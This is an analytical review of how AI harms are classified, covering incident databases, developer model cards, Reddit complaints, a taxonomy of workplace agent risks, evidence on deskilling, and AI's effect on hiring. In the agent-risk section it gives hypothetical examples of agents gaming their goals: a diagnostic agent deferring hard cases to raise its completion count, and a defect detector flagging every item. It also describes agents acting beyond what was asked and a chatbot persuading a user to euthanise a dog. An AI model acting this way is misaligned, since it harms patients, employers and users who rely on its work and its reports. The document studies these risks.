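Narayanan and Kapoor also accept limits to their argument. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also see value in deliberately attacking a model to find out what it can do, provided that people treat the results as an early warning and not as proof of safety. They agree that studying the model makes sense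 when the risk is that people will rely on its flawed legal or medical advice.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and the right place to act depends on the harm. The developer of a biased CV tool can check whether the same CV scores lower under a woman's name, but can't see a change like the retailer's Christmas cut-off.

Changes to the model's behaviour may also partly remedy deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard instructed DeepSeek V3.2 to protect users' skills by asking them questions instead of giving long answers straight away. When they asked for a recipe, for example, it asked about the request before helping. They tried this on only three simple examples and didn't measure whether anyone's skills improved. An employer could add a similar instruction to its own system, but would also have to give staff time to answer the questions.

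Job loss is different because it can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model. A capability evaluation can provide an early warning by showing which tasks a model does well enough to take over, but not whether employers will use it to replace people. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues noted that US government statisticians expected demand for translators to grow rapidly even as translation software improved, partly because the software had limits and partly because people would need more translation. Checking that forecast requires evidence about translators' work and pay, which tests of a translation model don't provide.

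## Taxonomies built from reported incidents

Much of the evidence about how AI affects people outside the laboratory comes from news stories, which curators of incident databases collect and label. Several research groups have built taxonomies from these collections. These taxonomies start from harm that has already happened, so they rely less than others on experts' guesses about what might go wrong. But they include only harm that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting.

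### Systems that did not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that AI's critics, like its promoters, tend to assume that the products work. Auditors of hiring tools, for instance, mostly check selection rates against the 80% threshold that US regulators use. They rarely ask whether the tool can identify good employees, so a tool that picked CVs at random would probably pass.

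Raji and colleagues studied how AI products fail, starting with more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC Repository. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a technology claimed to be AI or data-driven had led to the reported harm. They then tagged the cause of each failure and merged the tags into four categories.

| Category | Example | Where the fault entered |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face | The choice of task |
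| Engineering failures | An Idaho formula for disability benefits, based on records so faulty that its makers had to discard two-thirds of them | Data and model building |
| Post-deployment failures | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches | Use |
| Communication failures | Amazon promoting facial recognition with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%, then saying police should use 95% or 99% | Marketing and instructions |

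Impossible tasks, engineering failures and post-deployment failures roughly follow the order of development. Communication failures don't, because a researcher can overstate a result long before release and a salesperson can do so years after it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the taxonomy in its discussion of faulty products.

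The order is also less strict than it appears in the table. Hundreds of hospitals used a tool from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and outside researchers later found it poorly calibrated for other hospitals. Raji and colleagues class this as an engineering failure because the makers may have tested the tool too little, but it would also fit their post-deployment category for systems that can't cope with new conditions. They also class the lack of a working appeals process as an engineering failure. In Idaho, however, the staff who reviewed appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results, and the state could have given them both without changing the formula.

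Because every case had to involve a failure, the taxonomy leaves out harm from AI that works. ScaleFactor, a start-up, claimed that its software could replace small businesses' accountants. According to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand, and customers were harmed by receiving books full of errors. Raji and colleagues class this as an overstated capability. If the software had worked, accountants might have lost their jobs, but the case wouldn't have qualified for the study.

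### 499 generative AI incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) adapted this taxonomy to systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and added failures in how people use them. The study combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault.

Two of the researchers practised coding on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They recorded up to two harms and two kinds of victim per incident, and every failure mode that applied. If a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, one chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as if that had been the wrong decision.

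Their taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories. Autonomy, which includes impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, has the most incidents (178). Political and economic harm is next with 106, of which 95 involve political manipulation. The other categories are misinformation (84), societal and cultural harm (80), reputational harm (80), representation and toxicity (71), psychological harm (69), financial and business harm (62), privacy and security (47), human rights and civil liberties (14), physical harm (9) and environmental harm (2).

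The 14 failure modes fall into four groups, which follow the lifecycle more closely than the harms do:

| Group | Incidents | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86); poor-quality data (25) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, or false statements presented as fact (56); output that breaks the norms of its setting (36) |
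| Release | 9 | Failure to anticipate a plausible use (6); poor information about the system's limits (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); professionals failing to check output (23) |

About 60% of the incidents therefore involved a failure in use. Of the other 198, at most nine involved a failure only at release. If every incident was assigned at least one failure mode, at least 189 (about 38%) involved a failure in design or development. The AI Incident Database's timing codes place only about 2% of incidents before deployment, but they seem to record when the event happened rather than when its cause arose.

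Some harms often occur with particular failures. Autonomy, political, psychological and financial harms mostly occur with malicious use, and most of those incidents involve deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people. Privacy harms occur with problematic data collection. Human rights harms occur with hallucination, and in all but one of these cases somebody presented false AI-generated information in court. Such cases require two failures, since the model must invent a precedent and the lawyer must submit it without checking.

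Job loss and labour exploitation each appear once in the 499 incidents. "Financial/earnings loss" appears 52 times, but the financial incidents involving malicious use were mostly scams, fraud and extortion, so the count is a poor measure of lost wages. Harm to workers is easier to find under other headings. Twenty-six incidents come under "overburdening ecosystems", a harm that Li and colleagues added for cases such as magazine editors closing their submission portals after a flood of AI-generated stories. The heading for undisclosed or unwelcome use includes disputes over AI output that replaced human artists' work.

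### Users and victims

Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. Li and colleagues distinguish people who interact with a system directly and intentionally from everyone else, including whole communities and society. For example, if a fraudster clones a finance director's voice and persuades an employee to transfer money, the fraudster is the user and the company loses the money, even though the software did what its user wanted. Autonomy harms fell on a person or organisation other than the user in all but one case. Users were more likely to suffer from hallucination, and reputational harm was the only category that tended to fall on users.

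This weakens an ordinary check on dangerous products, which is that the people who choose to use them bear some of the risk. The fraudster risks little from the software, and the employee never agreed to anything. People whose work or likeness ends up in a model may have to sue its developer, which is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues conclude that outside bodies will probably have to reward or enforce safety measures. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, found that accountability doesn't necessarily increase even when a responsible party can be identified.

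They also recommend teaching the public about AI. That might help a lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster.

A failure that occurs during use may be preventable much earlier. The coders looked for the technical or human problem that contributed "most proximally" to the harm, which in a fraud is nearly always the fraudster's actions. Yet when Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. They suggest considering restrictions on access to such models, which would have to be in place before any misuse. In a May 2025 preprint, they wrote that most incidents were "caused by" use-related issues, but they changed this to "associated with" in the published version because news reports rarely contain enough information to establish a cause.

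### A different result from 639 incidents

An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez et al., 2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about victims. According to Li and colleagues, it used language models to classify 639 incidents by the type of harm, its origin and its victim. Autonomy harms were also the most common in that study, but the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most of the harm wasn't malicious.

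Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier study covered AI of all kinds. This is plausible because a deepfake usually targets someone other than its maker, while a driverless car can injure the person sitting in it. Hutiri and co-authors also found, in a study of speech generators, that most victims hadn't interacted with the system. The mix of incidents is also changing. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, describes a steady increase in incidents arising from use, including deepfake scams.

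But the studies also differed in method, and the definition of "interacting" could matter a great deal. If a woman applies for a job and the recruiter uses a tool to score her CV, Li and colleagues' definition would probably not count her as interacting with the tool, but a language model using a looser definition might count her. Suppose that, of 100 incidents, 40 harm the person operating the system, 45 harm people it scores or scans, and 15 harm bystanders. The share of victims who interacted with the system is 40% if the people it scores or scans don't count, and 85% if they do. Coding the same incidents under both definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition.

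Algorithmic management fits neither definition well. A delivery driver uses the company's app all day, so a database could record an unfair pay cut as harm to a user. But the company chose the system and may save money from the pay cut, while the driver can't change the system's settings. In cases involving workers, it is more useful to know who controls the system than who uses it.

### Harms that never become incidents

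The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. Even a common harm can therefore be almost absent from the data. If $N_h$ is the number of cases of harm $h$, and $p_h$ is the chance that a case reaches the database, the harm's share of the entries is

$$\frac{N_h\,p_h}{\sum_i N_i\,p_i}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 voice-cloning frauds in a year and 10,000 workers who lose skills because they rely on AI. If one fraud in five reaches the database but only one case of lost skill in 10,000 does, the database will contain 200 frauds and one case of lost skill. Fraud would make up over 99% of the entries but about 9% of the actual cases.

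Li and colleagues did not try to correct for this by guessing at slow consequences of the events they coded. They point out that declining critical thinking, addiction and isolation may fall mainly on users, so counting these harms could change the finding that most of the harm falls on people other than users. Other gaps arise because people have reasons not to report problems. Employees who use AI against company rules may hide it, and companies usually don't have to publish problems they find during testing. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* also found too little reporting by developers and users.

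In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies' filings to US financial regulators cover the types of risk seen in reported incidents. They merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and found filings from before and after the event for 1,901 of them. Companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents themselves. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. The law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which may not include losses borne by others.

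Labour incidents that do reach the news can still be hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the 721 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. The database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched for words such as "hiring" and "compensation", read the results and identified 57 labour-related incidents, or 8% of the total. "Scheduling" returned only six incidents, all about labour. "Compensation" returned 33, of which 22 weren't about labour in Ledford's sense.

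The OECD's incident monitor has a label for affected workers. The monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Ledford found 600 US incidents with that label between January 2023 and August 2024, concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had received heavy coverage. Warehouse workers with the same complaint would probably get less coverage.

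A search organised around jobs can find more than a single heading for job loss, and is a much better starting point for studying work. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,524 reports of incidents in which AI performed any of 171 occupational tasks, across 12 industries. This approach still depends on somebody reporting an incident.

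### What developers document

Developers might know about risks that never reach the news. Many describe them in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive information, usually because the developer had not filled in that part of the template.

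The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining 9,668 cards, counting repeats. They compared these with 967 risks from an earlier version of MIT's repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote most about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions) and about system failures and limitations (37%), which together make up 51% of the incidents. The other five categories differ more:

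| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The model's classifications agreed with a human's for 84% of a sample of 50 risks, so small differences in the table may not mean much. But the gap between 18% and 4% for socioeconomic and environmental harm is too large for such disagreements to explain. Researchers may be worrying about harms that are rare, or the harms may be common but rarely make the news. Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing Velázquez and co-authors' point that systemic harms develop slowly and are hard to trace. That is reasonable, but choosing between the two explanations would take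 evidence from outside the databases, such as employment and pay records.

Developers rarely mention this harm, but that is poor evidence that it is rare. A developer writing a model card knows that the model struggles with long texts, but probably doesn't know which employers will use it to replace staff. Many developers also don't write their own risk sections, since 96% of the sections were exact copies of others.

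### Complaints on Reddit

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from posts on Reddit, where workers can describe their own experience without waiting for a journalist to report it. The researchers collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026, and a language model selected about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. The model then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and organised the most common 20,000 into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without being given an existing taxonomy to follow.

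Three of the subcategories are directly about work:

- **Gig-work management** has 34,023 posts. It covers opaque systems for assigning jobs, errors in pay, unfair ratings and sudden deactivation. One worker accepted an order at 2.45 pm, and the app demanded a pick-up by 2.43 pm and then lowered the worker's punctuality score.
- **Job displacement and lost livelihoods** has 24,336 posts, about automation and falling pay.
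- **Automated hiring and evaluation** has 5,380 posts. One applicant spent nearly an hour recording answers to a dark screen and received a generic rejection within five minutes.

Algorithmic management is far more visible in these posts than in Li and colleagues' 499 incidents, partly because those incidents cover only generative AI. Posts about work also appear in other subcategories. In the surveillance subcategory, one person describes leaving a job on the first day after learning that AI was monitoring calls and productivity. In the subcategory for exaggerated claims about AI, employees complain that managers order them to use tools without understanding what the tools can do.

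The numbers don't measure how common each harm is. Delivery drivers have their own subreddits, and one driver can post every week, while a rejected applicant may post once or never find out that software made the decision. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. In a check of 100 posts, the model's selection was 70% precise, which suggests that about three in ten of the 575,000 posts don't describe harm from AI. Its category labels were more accurate, with 89% correct in a check of 60 posts.

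Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, almost certainly because of who writes on Reddit. Someone a bank's model has quietly turned down may not know there is anything to complain about, unlike someone whose chatbot gives bad tax advice. Rowe and colleagues found that their taxonomy fully covered 13 of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains and partly covered eight. It missed the concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which some posts mentioned, but too few for a subcategory.

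Reddit posts do record some slow harms. A subcategory with 19,100 posts covers addiction, dependency and over-reliance, and its definition includes a reduced ability to solve problems without AI. But people only post about a decline they notice, so a worker who loses skill while feeling more productive would not appear in the posts or the incident databases. Detecting that loss requires testing people's unaided work before and after they start using AI.

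## A taxonomy of AI agent risks tested with workers

Incident databases give employers little reason to suspect that their staff are losing skills, and without that suspicion employers won't test for the loss. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) started instead with 2,078 tasks from real jobs. They had a language model describe what could go wrong if AI agents did each task or helped people do it. They sorted these scenarios into 15 categories, then asked workers to judge the scenarios and try out the categories.

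### Agents, goals, environments and workers

The researchers kept DeepMind's three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) and divided the first two into smaller parts. An agent pursues a goal in an environment, which here means the databases, software and physical workspace it deals with. The agent may do something nobody asked for, the environment may supply outdated information, or the goal may poorly reflect what the employer wants. For instance, if a hospital rewards a diagnostic agent for the number of cases it completes, the agent may put off the difficult ones.

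Trouble can also come from a combination of parts that each seem to work. Two agents without rules for coordination may take conflicting actions. A quality-control agent with the goal of detecting as many defects as possible may classify every item as defective and stop the production line. Workers add five more pathways:

| Pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and worker | A worker relies on the agent too much |
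| Worker and worker | A manager directs staff according to targets that an AI system produced |
| Worker and environment | A warehouse laid out for robots endangers the people in it |
| Worker and goal | Clinical staff feel pressure to follow an automated triage score against their own judgement |
| Worker and whole system | So many parties share responsibility that a worker can't understand or contest a decision |

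Suppose an accounting firm introduces an agent that prepares tax returns. The firm rewards the agent for the number of returns it completes, and the agent's copy of the tax rules is a year old. An accountant approves the returns without reading them closely, because her manager has doubled her quota now that the agent does the drafting. A client then pays a fine for an incorrect return. The firm could have prevented this by changing the agent's goal, its environment, the accountant's checks or the manager's quota. Someone who examined only the model would have missed most of these options.

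### From 2,078 tasks to 15 categories

The tasks come from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in hundreds of occupations. La Malfa and colleagues used a subset of computer-based tasks for which employers are likely to use agents, covering 209 job roles in 20 industries. For example, one task of an acute care nurse is to diagnose conditions that could make a patient deteriorate rapidly.

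For each task, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, a description of their framework and asked for up to five risk scenarios. It produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task. The model also labelled each scenario with a pathway, a severity (minimal, limited, high or critical) and a deployment mode (augmentation or automation).

The researchers then added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study in which people tried to make working agents misbehave. They started from the taxonomy that Li and colleagues had built from generative AI incidents. GPT-4o mini matched the generated scenarios to its categories, and the researchers matched the real cases by hand. Where several scenarios had no suitable match, the researchers turned their common themes into new categories or subcategories. The final taxonomy has 15 categories and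 44 subcategories under four headings: agent execution, human, organisational and societal risks.

One of the 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from real incidents. The scenarios written by the language model supplied many examples of gradual skill loss, which reporters rarely cover.

The researchers compared the category definitions by computer to check that the categories were distinct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two categories was 0.01 for wording and 0.24 for meaning. This shows that the definitions differ, but two coders could still put the same scenario in different categories. A coder who looks at what the agent did would label the incorrect tax return an erroneous action, while one who looks at what happened to the firm would label it a financial loss. Measuring agreement between coders, for example with Krippendorff's alpha,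 would show how often this happens.

### What 45 workers thought of the scenarios

The researchers recruited 45 workers from 10 of the job roles. Each worker rated 10 scenarios about their own job against 10 criteria, on a scale of 1 to 5. The workers found the scenarios believable but only moderately new. The average rating was 4.03 for plausibility, 3.94 for connection to the task, 3.70 for usefulness, 3.62 for how easily somebody could act on the scenario, and 2.96 for originality.

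These ratings are useful evidence that the model didn't write nonsense, but they cover a small part of the collection. Workers in the same role rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings apply to about 100 different scenarios, just over 1% of the total.

The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rate all 8,356 scenarios, and it gave them an average plausibility score of 4.81. When GPT-4o rated a sample of 370 again, the two models agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a scenario was plausible, implausible or in between. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two models that each called a random 98% of scenarios plausible would agree about 96% of the time.

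Plausibility ratings also don't measure how often a risk occurs. A nurse can find a scenario entirely plausible and never see it happen in thirty years. The workers rated only risks that the model had generated, so their ratings couldn't be used to identify risks it had missed. None of the ten criteria covered whether the severity and deployment mode labels were correct, although the study's main findings depend on them.

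### Errors, lost skills and lost jobs

The table shows the categories that contain at least 1% of the generated scenarios.

| Category | Scenarios | Share of total | Under augmentation | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | 30.6% | 69% | 88% |
| Capability erosion | 1,782 | 21.3% | 97% | 21% |
| Operational failures | 744 | 8.9% | 17% | 60% |
| Defective outputs | 666 | 8.0% | 57% | 35% |
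| Reputational risks | 518 | 6.2% | 28% | 55% |
| Financial losses | 485 | 5.8% | 9% | 70% |
| Physical risks | 467 | 5.6% | 32% | 91% |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 350 | 4.2% | 26% | 89% |
| Psychological and social risks | 339 | 4.1% | 88% | 25% |
| Strategic failures | 293 | 3.5% | 19% | 71% |
| Employment displacement | 82 | 1.0% | 1% | 93% |

La Malfa and colleagues point out that these are shares of scenarios written by a language model, not estimates of how often these problems occur at work. Invented facts, for example, appear in only 57 scenarios, or 0.7%, whereas hallucination played a part in about 11% of Li and colleagues' real incidents. A different model or prompt might have produced different proportions.

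The researchers conclude that augmentation, where an agent assists a worker, isn't inherently safe. Employers often consider it the more responsible choice because a person remains involved, but that person may gradually stop checking the agent's work. Of the 1,782 scenarios about capability erosion, 1,420 involve a decline in judgement or oversight. For augmentation, the researchers recommend regular skill assessments and a protected right to overrule the agent. For automation, they recommend automatic fail-safes and audit trails.

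This advice is sensible, but the figures support it only weakly because the contrast between the two modes follows largely from their definitions. The study defines automation as leaving no worker in the task, so there is no worker who could lose the habit of checking. Displacement similarly requires that a worker is no longer needed, which makes "automation" the obvious label. A model that applied only the definitions, with no information about workplaces, would have produced figures close to 97% and 99%.

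The researchers also argue that erroneous actions mostly arise between the agent and the person rather than inside the model. But their labels are more evenly divided, with 45% of these scenarios at the capability layer and 51% at the human interaction layer. In 1,158 of the scenarios, the agent misreads data, a situation or someone's intention, which a better model would presumably do less often. The researchers are right that a confident tone can lead a worker to act on a mistake, so even a better model would need checks.

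### Classifying 130 risks

To test whether people could use the categories, La Malfa and colleagues recruited 26 workers who used AI daily in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Each worker classified five risks, for a total of 130, using three taxonomies presented in random order under neutral names: the new one, Li and colleagues' taxonomy, and the domain taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository.

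On a seven-point scale for ease of use, the workers gave the new taxonomy an average of 5.75 and Li and colleagues' taxonomy 5.46. In 130 direct comparisons, the new taxonomy won 54, lost 30 and tied 46. The researchers report that workers preferred it in 64% of decided cases, a figure that excludes ties. With ties included, it won 42% of comparisons.

The difference of 0.29 points is small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. It is statistically significant in the researchers' test ($t = 2.23$), but this test treats the 130 ratings as independent when they come from 26 people. Somebody who likes the new categories for one risk will probably like them for the next. If $m$ is the number of ratings per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's ratings, a rough correction is

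$$t_{\text{corrected}} \approx \frac{t}{\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

With five ratings each and a correlation of only 0.1, $t$ would drop to about 1.9, just below the usual threshold for significance. The workers may still have preferred the new taxonomy, but a study of this size can't firmly establish that they did.

The researchers were also testing their own scheme on the kind of risk they had designed it for. Li and colleagues wanted to classify public incidents, many of them deepfakes and scams, so their categories were unlikely to suit office work better. One participant, a family doctor, said the new taxonomy captured the harm to a patient who receives the wrong medication, while MIT's emphasised the technical failure. The focus on the patient's harm is an advantage for somebody who has to explain the risk to a hospital.

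With MIT's taxonomy, workers put 52% of the risks in a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The researchers left the taxonomy out of the direct comparisons because, they said, such a broad category made it look easy to use when it didn't describe the risks well. They have a point, since a category that covers half the cases doesn't help an employer much. But erroneous actions, defective outputs and operational failures make up 47.5% of the generated scenarios, so many of the workers may have classified them correctly. Ease ratings are limited for any taxonomy, because people can find one easy to use and still misclassify risks.

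The test didn't include a taxonomy organised by lifecycle stage, so it can't show whether employers should sort risks by stage or by context. The doctor might well have rated a lifecycle scheme lower, but her hospital might have found it more useful for deciding whether to call the provider about the model or change the agent's permissions itself. To test this, a study would need to give people a risk and ask them who should do what about it, as well as which label fits.

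### Evidence of lost skill

Field evidence for capability erosion is much thinner than its share of the scenarios might suggest. The best-known example is still a study by Budzyń and co-authors of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the introduction, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after it, the rate fell to 22.4% (145 of 648).

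The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients to groups at random, so differences in patients or season may have affected the results. The AI may also have caused the decline without permanently damaging anybody's skill. A doctor who expects the AI to draw a box around each growth may search less actively on days without it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, of at least 5 mm.

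| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's polyp detection differed significantly from its level before the AI, after adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding estimate in Poland was 0.69, which is outside that interval, although the two studies counted different growths.

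Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss may disappear once people practise without the tool. But most employers that introduce AI intend to keep it, so their staff will be in the position of the Polish doctors and may have to work without it if the system fails.

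The Norwegian trial is also a limited test of dependence, because the experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI and may not have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

The assessment *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) describes the field evidence as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. In aviation, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to notice what was happening, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The 1,782 generated scenarios similarly emphasise judgement and oversight. But GPT-4o mini was presumably trained on text about the pilots, so the similarity isn't separate evidence.

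Laboratory studies give more control over what people do but are less realistic. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse after the researchers took it away. People who struggle with puzzles may be more likely to ask, which would explain some of the difference. How much people thought for themselves while help was available seemed to matter most.

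*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a study in which knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models. The study found gaps in how they did their work. The diaries alone can't show whether a gap arose because someone had forgotten how to write a report, for example, or only because they had planned their week around a tool that writes one in ten minutes.

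### What single tasks leave out

Only 0.4% of the risks that La Malfa and colleagues collected are risks to society, a share they attribute to having asked about one task at a time. The same method probably explains why only 82 scenarios concern lost jobs.

Suppose an accounting firm employs ten junior accountants, each with ten tasks of equal length, and an agent saves them a fifth of the time on every task. Across all the tasks, the firm saves the working time of two people. It doesn't dismiss anyone, but when two of the juniors leave, it doesn't replace them. Someone assessing any single task would see a faster accountant and perhaps a risk of careless checking, but not the loss of two jobs. Under the study's definitions, every one of these tasks is augmentation.

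Other effects depend on what happens outside the firm. Lower costs might bring in enough new clients to keep all ten juniors busy. Or competitors might cut their prices and stop recruiting too, until graduates accept lower pay for the jobs that remain. A prompt about how to reconcile a client's accounts is unlikely to lead a model to mention either possibility.

A list of occupational tasks also covers only people who have jobs. O\*NET describes what a junior accountant does, so it can help a researcher find risks to junior accountants, but it may miss risks to a graduate whom no firm hires, because that graduate performs none of these tasks. La Malfa and colleagues note that because O\*NET describes American occupations, it may also miss informal work and conditions in other countries.

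### The missing white-collar jobs

A shortfall in hiring should be easier to see in national employment figures. In November 2026 RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the US labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that it extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in US white-collar employment and compared the result with the actual number of jobs. The trend implied about 33.4 million jobs, but there were about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. According to the report, the shortfall came from employers not hiring workers rather than from layoffs.

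They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The report's subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is less cautious. RAISE US is a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), it started with more than $500 million, and its partners include Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its purpose gives it a reason to take job losses seriously, but some of its partners sell AI.

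The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 even without AI, about 32.2 million jobs would be expected after seven years, and the shortfall would be under 0.4 million. But some evidence doesn't rely on the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

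Remote work may also help explain the falling share of early-career workers among new hires. Researchers who analysed 650 million hiring records from four advanced economies found that remote work was more closely linked to this decline than AI was, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026). Employers may hesitate to take on trainees who will rarely sit near experienced colleagues. This could happen in the occupations that use AI most, which makes the two explanations hard to separate by comparing occupations.

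Several other studies have found no clear loss of employment in occupations exposed to AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, argue that such results are too imprecise to be very reassuring. In one comparison, workers reported saving about 0.36 hours for every hour they used AI. If employers turned all of that saving into job cuts, employment would fall by 0.36 units for each unit of working time spent with AI. The data were consistent with a fall of up to 0.39, so they didn't rule out even this extreme case.

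AI alone might not account for all 1.5 million jobs. In the same surveys, US workers reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours through generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. If employers had cut white-collar jobs by the same percentage, about 0.5 to 0.7 million would be missing. The true figure could be higher, because white-collar workers probably save more time than the average worker and some employers may have stopped hiring in expectation of larger savings later.

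### How a coding assistant reduced hiring

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) separates the effects of AI from those of other causes at individual firms. It studies 5,414 multinational firms that used GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for managing software code. In January 2023, GitHub launched a business version of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers programmers' questions.

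Firms that adopted Copilot early had already been hiring faster than others, so comparing them with the rest would be misleading. But large firms review their software contracts on a schedule, and buying a new product is easier during a review, when the lawyers and security staff are already involved. A firm with a review in spring 2023 was therefore more likely to adopt Copilot early than a firm with a review a year later. The schedules predated Copilot, so this difference was unrelated to the firms' hiring plans. A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review.

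Raymond and Dillon used this difference to estimate the effect of Copilot on firms that adopted it because of the timing of their review. These firms hired 29% fewer technical workers per quarter, about 39 instead of 55. They didn't lay off more people, and their total technical workforce didn't change measurably in the first year. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals didn't fall after the reviews, which makes a general hiring freeze an unlikely explanation.

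The reduction fell mainly on beginners whose jobs were largely coding. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones stayed the same. Earlier experiments had found that novices gain the most from AI on individual tasks, so those results alone would have suggested better prospects for junior programmers.

Copilot assists programmers, so La Malfa and colleagues' definitions would class it as augmentation, which accounts for about 1% of their displacement scenarios. The study of Copilot is much stronger evidence than those labels, and it suggests that employers shouldn't assume an assistant poses little threat to jobs. Helping each worker do more can reduce the number of workers a firm needs.

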